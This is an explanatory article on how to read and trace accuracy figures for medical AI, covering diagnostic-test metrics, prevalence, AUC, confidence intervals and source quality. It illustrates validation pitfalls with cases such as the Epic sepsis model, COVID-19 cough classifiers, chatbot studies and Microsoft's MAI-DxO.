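# Tracing accuracy figures for medical AI to their primary sources

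## What sensitivity, specificity and accuracy measure

An accuracy figure for a medical AI system summarises how often the system reached the right answer on cases whose answers the testers knew. Researchers publish these figures in journals, companies put them in product announcements, and journalists and politicians repeat them, often in short claims such as "this AI is 95% accurate at reading scans".

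That sentence could mean several different things. The system may have found 95% of the cancers in a set of scans. It may have cleared 95% of the healthy people, in which case it could still have missed most of the cancers. Perhaps 95% of the people it flagged had cancer, or it labeled 95% of all the scans correctly. The number may also be an AUC score of 0.95, which is not a share of patients. Any of these figures could be based on forty scans or forty thousand. A patient with a positive scan wants to know how likely the disease is, and a hospital wants to know how many cancers the system would miss, but neither can learn this from the claim alone. A reader who guesses the missing detail can be wrong by a factor of ten.

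### The two-by-two table

In most studies of diagnostic tests, researchers apply the test to a group of people, use a better method to find out which of them have the condition, and count how often the two agree. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting such studies, call the test under evaluation the index test and the better method the reference standard. In a study of medical AI, the AI system is the index test. The reference standard is the best available way of establishing who has the condition, such as a biopsy or a period of follow-up. It is seldom free of error, and choosing a different one can change the figures.

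If the index test gives a yes-or-no answer, every person in the study falls into one of four cells:

| | Has the condition | Does not have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Test result positive | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Test result negative | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The common measures are all fractions of this table.

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of people with the condition whom the test flags.
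- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of people without the condition whom the test clears.
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged people who have the condition.
- Negative predictive value = TN / (TN + FN), the share of cleared people who do not have it.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all cases the test gets right.

In machine-learning papers, sensitivity is often called "recall" and positive predictive value "precision", as the University of Florida's *Understanding Key Classification Metrics* (2026) notes. Outside the research literature, "accuracy" can mean any of the five measures or some other performance score.

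Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the number of true positives as the numerator. Sensitivity divides it by the number of people who have the disease, while positive predictive value divides it by the number who test positive. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity is calculated among people known to have the disease, but at the time of testing nobody knows who has it. A predictive value starts from the test result, which the doctor and patient do know.

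ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Researchers tested it on 894 women from a later period than the patients used to build it, and 434 of the 894 women had a malignant tumour. At a probability cut-off of 10%, ADNEX classified 578 women as high risk, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. It classified the other 316 as low risk, of whom 20 had cancer and 296 had a benign tumour. Its sensitivity was 414/434, or 95%, and its specificity was 296/460, or 64%. Its positive predictive value was 72%, its negative predictive value 94% and its accuracy 79%. A writer could truthfully quote 95% to promote ADNEX or 64% to criticise it, using the same results.

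### How prevalence changes the figures

Nearly half of the women in the ADNEX study had cancer, whereas almost everyone who attends screening is healthy. Suppose 10,000 people attend a screening programme and 60 of them have cancer. That share, 0.6%, is the prevalence. Suppose also an AI system reads the scans with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

Of the 60 people with cancer, the system flags 48 and misses 12. Of the 9,940 without cancer, it clears 9,443 and wrongly flags 497. So 545 people receive a positive result, and 48 of them have cancer. In a clinic for people with symptoms, the same system might read scans from 10,000 people of whom 1,000 have cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it flags 800 of the 1,000 and wrongly flags 450 of the 9,000 without cancer.

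| Measure | Prevalence 0.6% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48 / 60 = 80% | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| Specificity | 9,443 / 9,940 = 95% | 8,550 / 9,000 = 95% |
| Accuracy | 9,491 / 10,000 = 94.9% | 9,350 / 10,000 = 93.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 48 / 545 = 8.8% | 800 / 1,250 = 64% |
| Negative predictive value | 9,443 / 9,455 = 99.9% | 8,550 / 8,750 = 97.7% |

In the screening programme, then, "this AI is 95% accurate" is a fair description of a system whose positive results are wrong about ten times out of eleven. Nothing is broken. The healthy outnumber the sick by so much that a 5% error rate among them produces ten times as many false alarms as there are cancers found. The general formula is

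positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

Accuracy also has a form that contains the prevalence:

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence).

Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and when a disease is rare, nearly all the weight falls on specificity. The accuracy in the first column is therefore almost identical to the specificity, and the 12 missed cancers barely lower it.

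Sensitivity and specificity are constant in the table only because the example holds them fixed. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. All five figures would therefore probably change if a real system were moved from a screening programme to a clinic for patients with symptoms.

A program can have high accuracy without detecting any disease. If it labels all 10,000 screened people healthy, it is right about the 9,940 who are healthy and wrong about the 60 who have cancer. Its accuracy is 99.4%, well above the 94.9% of the system that found 48 cancers, but its sensitivity is zero. Van Calster and colleagues observe that it becomes easier to score well on accuracy this way the further the prevalence is from one half. Sensitivity alone can also mislead, because a program that labels everyone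 ill finds every cancer but has a specificity of zero. Quoting sensitivity and specificity together reveals the flaw in each program.

A better system can even have a lower accuracy. ADNEX's probabilities were too low for the 894 women, who had 23% more cancers than the model predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities and kept the cut-off at 10%, sensitivity rose, specificity fell, and accuracy dropped markedly. This happened because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, while a 10% cut-off makes sense only for someone who thinks a missed cancer is much worse. Cleveland Clinic's *How accurate is your new tool or technology* advises readers to pass over any technology that advertises its percent accuracy and look for one with a better measure. That is good advice when the percentage is reported alone, but it seems too strict when the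 full two-by-two table is reported with it, since a reader can then calculate the other measures.

### Thresholds and the AUC

Like many AI systems, ADNEX produces a score, and somebody has to choose the decision threshold, the score at or above which the result counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but also wrongly flags more healthy ones. The 10% threshold for ADNEX means that surgeons will accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one performed on a woman with cancer. The ADNEX researchers consulted clinicians in different countries, who considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. Each threshold produces another two-by-two table from the same model and patients, and therefore another sensitivity, specificity and accuracy.

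The AUC describes the scores without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 means that every person with the disease scores higher than every person without it.

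An AUC of 0.94 therefore means that the sick person has the higher score in 94% of such pairs, not that the system classifies 94% of patients correctly. Suppose a woman with cancer scores 8% and a healthy woman scores 3%. The model has ranked them correctly, so the pair counts fully toward the AUC. But with a threshold of 10%, the model classifies both women as low-risk and misses the cancer.

ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 and an accuracy of 79% in the same 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, because the women would stay in the same order. But no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. The model would miss all 434 cancers and classify only the 460 benign tumours correctly, so its accuracy would fall from 79% to 51%.

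The two measures are mathematically linked, but only loosely. Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022), in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, show that for a ROC curve of regular shape the AUC is an upper limit on accuracy, the share of people the test classifies correctly, when the sick and the healthy are equally numerous. In one of their datasets, a hormone test in 79 young patients had an AUC of 0.922 and classified 83.5% correctly at the threshold where sensitivity and specificity were about equal. By their formulas, a test with an AUC of 0.94 would classify roughly 88% correctly at that kind of threshold. In the screening programme of 10,000, a system with a sensitivity and specificity of 88% would flag more than 1,200 people, of whom about 53 would have cancer.

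According to Machine Learning Times, journalists covering a Google model that predicted patients' deaths mistook its AUC of 0.95 for its accuracy, although the researchers had not claimed 95% accuracy.

Statisticians disagree about the value of the AUC even when it is read correctly. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, a study of tests for reading CT scans of the colon, contains the objection that ranking random pairs is of no use in the clinic because "patients do not attend outpatient clinics in pairs". The AUC also averages over thresholds that no clinic would use. Van Calster and colleagues defend it as a clear description of how well a model separates the sick from the healthy, and recommend that researchers always report it, but they add that no AUC, however high, shows by itself that a model is useful. The two positions are closer than they sound, because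 the AUC can be a reasonable way to compare scoring systems on the same patients even though it is a poor way to tell a patient what a result means.

### Confidence intervals

All of these figures come from samples, and a different sample of patients would have given a somewhat different number. The 95% confidence interval indicates the size of this variation. Researchers calculate it with a method that, over many repeated samples, would produce a range containing the true value 95% of the time. The 95% is unrelated to the system's accuracy.

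Suppose an AI system gets 50 of 76 cases right, which is 65.8%. For a proportion p in a sample of n, a simple approximation to the interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.658 and n = 76, the second term is 0.107, so the interval runs from about 55% to 76%, and the data are compatible with any accuracy in that range. If the system had got 500 of 760 right, the percentage would be the same, but the interval would run from 62% to 69%.

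The precision of each measure depends on the denominator of its fraction. In a screening study of 10,000 people, 60 of whom have the condition, specificity is calculated from the other 9,940. A result of 9,443 out of 9,940 gives a confidence interval less than one percentage point wide. Sensitivity is calculated from only the 60 people with the condition, and for 48 out of 60 the interval runs from about 70% to 90%.

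Real studies of chatbots show the same spread. A language model that suggests diagnoses usually produces a list, so there is no two-by-two table, and "accuracy" becomes the share of cases in which the list was good enough. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September 2024, on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's first suggestion was correct in 52% of them (95% confidence interval 44% to 61%). The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on its list in 78.3% (70.7% to 84.8%). If suggestions that were very close or potentially helpful also count, the figure is 97.9% (94.0% to 99.6%). The intervals account for chance in the selection of cases, but not for which of the three definitions of a right answer a headline writer uses.

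Brodeur and colleagues also tested the later model o1 on the records of 76 real emergency patients at one Boston hospital. Using only what staff knew when each patient first arrived, o1 listed up to five diagnoses. The list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, which works out at 51 of 76. The article's text doesn't include an interval for this figure, but the formula above gives roughly 57% to 78%.

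### Primary sources and unsourced figures

A reader can do these calculations only with the document that reports the counts. Los Angeles Harbor College Library's *Citations* gives students the general rule that a primary source reports original content and a secondary source refers to content first reported elsewhere. Accuracy figures need a slightly narrower definition. The primary source is the document in which the people who made the measurement report it with its methods and results: the patients, the reference standard, the threshold, and the number of right and wrong answers. A newspaper article, lecture or later paper that repeats the figure is a secondary source.

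An unsourced figure is a number given with no reference, or with a reference that does not lead to the measurement. A figure is still unsourced if its reference is a news story that names no study, or an answer from a chatbot. *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), rules out citing AI-generated material as a primary source. An unsourced figure may well be correct, but nobody can tell from the figure itself, whether the claim is "95% accurate" or "AI misses half of all cancers".

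Some documents fit the definition of a primary source less neatly. The emergency-room study first came out as a preprint, a paper posted before a journal has reviewed it. In the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) reported 79 emergency patients and a score of 65.8% on arrival. The journal version reports 76 patients and 67.1%, and its title no longer includes "superhuman". Both are primary sources for their own numbers, and a writer who quotes either must make clear which one it is. The ICMJE asks authors to label preprints for this reason. Combining the preprint's 65.8% with the journal's 76 patients would give 50 correct cases, a plausible whole number that neither version reports.

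A company blog post is a primary source for what the company said about its product and when, but rarely for the measurement itself. Such posts tend to give the percentage and leave out the patients, the reference standard and the counts. If the post links to a technical report that includes these details, the report is the primary source for the measurement.

A regulator's device summary is the public document that accompanies a decision to let a device onto the market. If the manufacturer never published its test elsewhere, the summary may be the only public account of it. The summary can then serve as the primary source, provided it describes the test and gives enough numbers for a reader to rebuild the table. A summary that gives only one sensitivity figure and a statement that the device met its goals is not much better as a source than the blog.

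In a systematic review of test accuracy, researchers search for all the relevant studies, judge their reliability and combine their results, as Cochrane's *What are diagnostic test accuracy reviews* explains. The review is the primary source for the combined estimate but a secondary source for the result of any single study, and the ICMJE warns that reviews do not always reflect the original work accurately. Many of the studies covered by *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a systematic review from 2025, had not printed a two-by-two table. Where they could, the reviewers rebuilt one from the number of sick and healthy children and the reported sensitivity and specificity, using the same arithmetic as in the screening example. Those tables first appear in the review, but the measurements come from the original studies, so anyone checking the figures needs both.

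A press release is a secondary source for the measurement, even though it often comes from the institution that did the research. Its wording can depart from the paper's even when its numbers are right. The release for the emergency-room study opened with the claim that the model "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called the paper excellent but that sentence too optimistic. The model had written lists of possible diagnoses from text records, as a second opinion, and had made no decisions about patients. Physicians had scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

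## How the test cases and the setting change the figure

Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health-record software, offers hospitals a model that warns staff of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. In 2024 researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran the model's second version during 198,494 hospital visits without showing its scores to staff. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 for the same scores on the same patients, each calculated with a different definition of sepsis.

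All three figures are correct. Other test conditions can change the result as much or more, and most change it in a predictable direction.

### The reference standard and unverified patients

The three definitions exist because hospitals, researchers and public-health agencies count sepsis for different purposes, and each definition covers a different set of patients.

| Definition | Main use | Visits counted as sepsis | AUC |
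|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public-health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Which sepsis definition the model did best under also depends on the measure. The paper's summary describes performance as highest for Sepsis-3, which is true of the model's precision but not of its AUC.

An imperfect reference standard can make an accuracy figure too low or too high. If its errors are unrelated to the AI's errors, some of the AI's right answers are marked wrong, and the figure comes out too low. If the standard and the AI tend to miss the same patients, the figure comes out too high, because nobody counts those patients as missed.

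Sometimes researchers apply the reference standard to only some of the patients. A biopsy is unpleasant and carries risks, so doctors rarely perform one on a person whose scan looks normal. The resulting distortion is called verification bias. In the screening programme from the previous section, the AI flagged 48 of 60 cancers and wrongly flagged 497 of the 9,940 healthy people. If doctors biopsied everyone the AI flagged but only one in ten of those it cleared, they would find about 1 of the 12 missed cancers and confirm about 944 people as healthy. Among the people with a biopsy, sensitivity would then be 48/49, or 98%, instead of the true 80%, and specificity would be 944/1,441, or 66%, instead of the true 95%.

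If doctors biopsy nobody the AI cleared and count all of those people as healthy, measured sensitivity rises to 100%. Following the cleared patients for a year or two reduces the problem, since many of the missed cancers will become apparent in that time.

### Easy and hard cases

Dutta and colleagues also separated visits that ended with the patient going home from the emergency department from those that ended in admission. The model's AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.92 for the 135,163 visits in the first group and 0.75 for the 43,247 in the second. Ranking a patient with sepsis above someone who is seriously ill for a different reason is harder than ranking them above someone with a sprained ankle, and doctors need most help with the harder comparison. The overall AUC of 0.89 doesn't show how much weaker the model is among admitted patients.

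Spectrum bias is the distortion caused by test cases that are easier or harder than those the system will be used on. Obvious cases of disease raise sensitivity and obviously healthy people raise specificity, so a test set with many of both produces a high AUC. A test set made up of borderline cases lowers all three figures.

The healthy group can also differ from the sick group in some way, other than the disease, that the AI can detect. COVID-19 cough tests became the best-known example. In September 2020, Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana reported in *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings* that a model built at MIT could detect the infection from a forced cough recorded on a phone, with a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. They had collected coughs and answers to a short questionnaire through a website. They took every volunteer who reported having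 COVID-19 and an equal number of randomly chosen uninfected volunteers, 5,320 people in all, and used 4,256 of them to train the model and 1,064 to test it.

The two famous percentages apply only to people in the test group who reported an official test result. Others had relied on a doctor's opinion or their own, and the model's results matched self-diagnoses much less often. Among people without symptoms, for whom such a test would be most useful, sensitivity was 100% but specificity was 83.2%, so the model would have flagged about one in six of those who were uninfected.

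Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), working with the UK government, later tested the approach on a much larger scale. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* used recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory (PCR) test results, of whom 23,514 had tested positive. With the recordings split at random into training and test sets, as in earlier studies, the best model had an AUC of 0.846. However, many of the infected volunteers had taken a PCR test because they felt ill, and the uninfected volunteers were much less likely to have symptoms, so a model that detected only chest symptoms would have scored well. The correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 among the volunteers, against 0.15 in a simulated sample of the general population.

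The researchers built a second test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched so that every combination of age band, gender, recruitment route and main symptoms had equal numbers of each. On this set the AUC was 0.619, not far above chance. They also simulated screening of the general population and compared the recordings with a questionnaire about symptoms and personal details. In one version of the simulation, the AUC was 0.757 for the questionnaire, 0.733 for the recordings and 0.787 for the two together.

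Matching removes symptoms that COVID-19 does cause, so 0.619 measures what a recording adds to facts that people can report themselves, not the overall accuracy of cough tests. Anybody deciding whether to pay for such a test needs to know how much the recording adds, and Coppock and colleagues found that it adds little. They trained new models and did not test MIT's, so their work doesn't show what MIT's model would have scored. But Laguarta and colleagues had drawn their uninfected volunteers at random, without matching them for symptoms, which leaves their result open to the same objection. High scores were common in other studies too. By July 2022, Coppock and colleagues had found 93 papers on detecting COVID-19 from sound, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90.

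*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds*, a June 2026 meta-analysis of seven studies, reports a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 89%. Before relying on those figures, a reader should check whether the people without tuberculosis were healthy or had coughs from other illnesses.

### Data leakage and thresholds

Data leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the system before or during the test. In its simplest form, the same patient appears in both the training data and the test data. A cough model could then recognise a voice from its training data, and its score would reflect how well it recognises people. Leakage raises figures, sometimes to nearly 100%. Coppock and colleagues prevented this kind of leakage by putting each participant in only one of the two sets. Their randomly divided data still produced the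 inflated figure of 0.846, so a study without overlap can still be badly biased by its choice of volunteers.

A less obvious form of leakage comes from doctors' own actions. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, and would then learn nothing new from a score that rises afterwards. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons that version performed poorly in outside tests.

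Researchers can check for this problem by discarding every score that the model produced after doctors had begun to act. When Dutta and colleagues tested the second version this way, discarding scores that followed an order for antibiotics or a blood culture did not lower the AUC under Sepsis-3, but discarding those that followed an order for lactate, a blood test used to investigate sepsis, lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues made a similar check at four other health systems, and the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. It is therefore still uncertain how much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis comes from the doctors' actions.

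Choosing the threshold after seeing the results also usually makes a system look more accurate than it is. In any group of patients, some thresholds produce fewer errors by chance than they would in the next group, and a researcher looking for the best threshold will tend to pick one of these. The effect is larger in smaller groups. The thresholds Laguarta and colleagues reported are points on ROC curves drawn from the test subjects themselves, with one threshold for the officially tested people and another for the whole test group. The fair procedure is to fix the threshold on separate data and then apply it unchanged.

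Choosing a threshold after seeing the results does no harm if the researchers present it as a choice. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each health system to give a sensitivity of 60%, so that figure is a choice rather than a finding. At that sensitivity, they found that specificity ranged from 83% to 96%, and that between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could end up with a very different sensitivity.

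### New hospitals and new versions

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2025) distinguishes two ways of testing a finished model. In internal validation, researchers use cases that the model has not processed but that come from the same dataset as the training cases. In external validation, they use data from elsewhere, such as another hospital. Scanners, laboratory methods, record-keeping and patients vary between hospitals, so accuracy figures are usually lower in external validation.

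The first version of Epic's sepsis model is the standard cautionary example. Epic released it in 2018, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and sold it to hundreds of American hospitals. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. The patient had or later developed sepsis in 12% of the stays with an alert.

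The change of hospital may explain only part of that gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. Epic had therefore measured how well the model predicted the sepsis that doctors noticed, at the time they noticed it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after doctors had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Because the hospital and the reference standard changed together, these two results can't show how much each contributed. At Mass General Brigham, changing the definition alone moved the AUC by 0.09, which suggests that the definition matters a good deal.

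Results with the first version varied widely at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with harder cases, those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses at once.

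Epic released the second version in 2022, and each hospital now adjusts it to its own past patients before use. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on the same patients, covering 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The first version had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and the second from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own figure for the second version was 0.83 to 0.86, so two of the four outside results were better than Epic's. The paper cites a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as the source for Epic's figure, so readers cannot check it.

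Even the improved figures depend on how the researchers counted predictions and cases. The AUC of 0.90 at Emory is based on one result per hospital visit. It fell to 0.76 when Wong and colleagues treated every score as a separate prediction of sepsis at any later time in the stay. They also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and therefore excluded patients who already met the definition of sepsis by then. This removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those patients counted as missed, the sensitivity of 60% would become about 42%. Excluding them is defensible, because a patient who arrives with sepsis does not need a forecast, but a hospital hoping to catch every case would want to know that they were left out.

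As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations used the second version of the Epic sepsis model and more than 100 still used the first, so "the Epic sepsis model" could mean either. The AUC of 0.63 is for the first version and the AUC of 0.92 is for the second, and it is a mistake to quote either figure for a hospital running the other version.

Recent reviews show how typical the first version's fall was. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a meta-analysis from January 2025, found that AUCs tended to fall in new hospitals, but by less than earlier work had suggested. It suggests that the AUC may hide part of the decline in performance. In a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, the models' AUCs fell only mildly at a new hospital, but the models scored worse there than making no predictions would have on a measure that rewarded timely warnings. The orthopaedic guide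 cites an earlier review in which most models did worse on outside data, and almost a quarter lost more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) covers only six models. All six did somewhat worse on outside data, often with the largest fall in specificity. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, puts the average sensitivity at 77% in internal validation and 73% in external validation. The confidence interval for the external figure is 61% to 81%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

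Averages also hide how much the change in performance varies between models. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a review from September 2026, includes a model using brain-wave recordings that was 99.7% accurate on its original data and 99.9% accurate elsewhere. It also includes a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. A model using movement and handwriting fell from a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of about 82% to between 38% and 65% when researchers tested it on languages left out of its training. A reader who has only an internal figure can expect a lower one elsewhere, probably by a few points, but there is no standard amount to subtract.

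### Who operates the system

A figure can also fall when the patients' details stay the same but a different person uses the system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

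The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had in mind. The conditions part of an answer counted as correct if at least one condition was on the doctors' list. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

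| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

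Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in barely a third of cases, less often than the control group. The two groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action.

The table shows that the loss happened in two stages. First, participants often left out information that the models needed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message described only part of the problem. Second, participants were hardly better than chance at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark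 room.

Tests without human participants did not predict these results. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with another language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the participants had.

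The conditions of the experiment also need stating. The participants were only acting out an illness. The data date from August to October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether the people using them would too. The contrast between 94.9% and 34.5% is also the most dramatic one available. For the course of action, which matters more to a sick person at home, the models working alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so accuracy had less room to fall when people used them.

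The journal later corrected one of the article's graphs. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Publisher Correction*, explain that the vertical axes showing the models' scores alone were labelled 0, 20, 80, 60, 80 and 100, with the first 80 printed in place of 40. The correction changed no results, but a reader of the original graph could have taken 40% for 80%. Copies downloaded before the correction still have the wrong labels, so it is worth checking the journal's page for corrections before quoting any figure.

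### Tests designed to find failures

Test conditions can lower a figure as well as raise it. In April 2026, *BMJ Open* published an audit of chatbots by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues. The publisher's announcement was titled *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, and CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, headlined its story *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Someone who saw only these headlines might conclude that chatbots give bad advice on half of all medical questions.

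The researchers tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025, 14 months before publication. They asked each chatbot 50 questions, ten apiece on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They chose these topics because misinformation about them is common, and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* gives as examples whether 5G causes cancer and how much raw milk to drink. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it does not measure how often chatbots fail on ordinary questions. The researchers acknowledge that it may have overstated how common problematic answers are.

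Two experts on each topic graded the answers. They counted an answer as problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional advice could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or be harmed. This is broader than "false", because the experts also considered whether an answer was complete and whether it gave unscientific claims too much weight. By this standard, 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic, with 30% rated "somewhat" and 19.6% "highly" problematic. A writer who wanted to defend chatbots could quote only the 19.6%, which is just as accurate as the headline figure.

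Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, and closed questions, which often had one correct answer, produced the other 9. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition. A different choice of topics or question types would therefore have changed the total.

The BMJ Group announcement's figure of 29 highly problematic answers out of 50 for Grok looks doubtful. It would leave only 20 for the other four chatbots combined, which is hard to reconcile with the announcement's statement that the quality of answers did not differ significantly between chatbots. The 29 may be Grok's total of problematic answers of both kinds, but this can only be checked in the paper.

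The announcement and CIDRAP identify the versions tested only by brand names such as "ChatGPT", which companies keep when they replace the underlying model. A fair summary would be that, in February 2025, experts judged half of the answers from five chatbots at least somewhat problematic when the questions were meant to provoke bad advice on topics where misinformation is common.

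## What "better than doctors" compares

The claim that an AI system is "better than doctors" compares two scores, and the doctors' score depends on the test conditions as much as the AI's does. The comparator is the person, group or method that researchers measure the AI against. Changing the comparator can halve or double the AI's lead, even if the AI's answers stay the same.

Five facts about a human comparator matter most:

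- Which doctors took part. A family doctor and an oncologist would score differently on a rare cancer.
- How many took part. Doctors vary widely, so a result from two of them may depend on which two the researchers recruited.
- What aids they had. Doctors at work look things up, ask colleagues and refer patients to specialists.
- What task they did. Listing five possible diagnoses is easier than committing to one, and reading a record is different from examining a patient.
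- How the graders scored the answers. A score can be the share of cases with the right diagnosis or the share of points earned for a written answer. Graders who know which answers came from the AI may also favour one side.

It also helps to know whether the AI and the doctors worked on the same cases at the same time. Some researchers test the AI themselves but take the doctors' scores from an older study.

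### MAI-DxO against doctors without references

MAI-DxO, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, has one language model play five doctors discussing a case. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading theory, one watches costs, and one checks the work for consistency. King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the system had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of published cases, "a rate more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians".

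The measurement comes from a preprint released with the announcement. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects them for difficulty and teaching value. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a single diagnosis. A language model with access to the full report answers the questions and generates plausible results for tests the patient never had. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct because it would lead to largely the same treatment as the published diagnosis.

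For comparison, the researchers recruited 21 doctors in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. All 21 worked alone through a chat window and were told not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. They averaged 11.8 minutes per case, and their average accuracy over 764 attempts was 19.9%. MAI-DxO's best score was 85.5%, which is 4.3 times as high.

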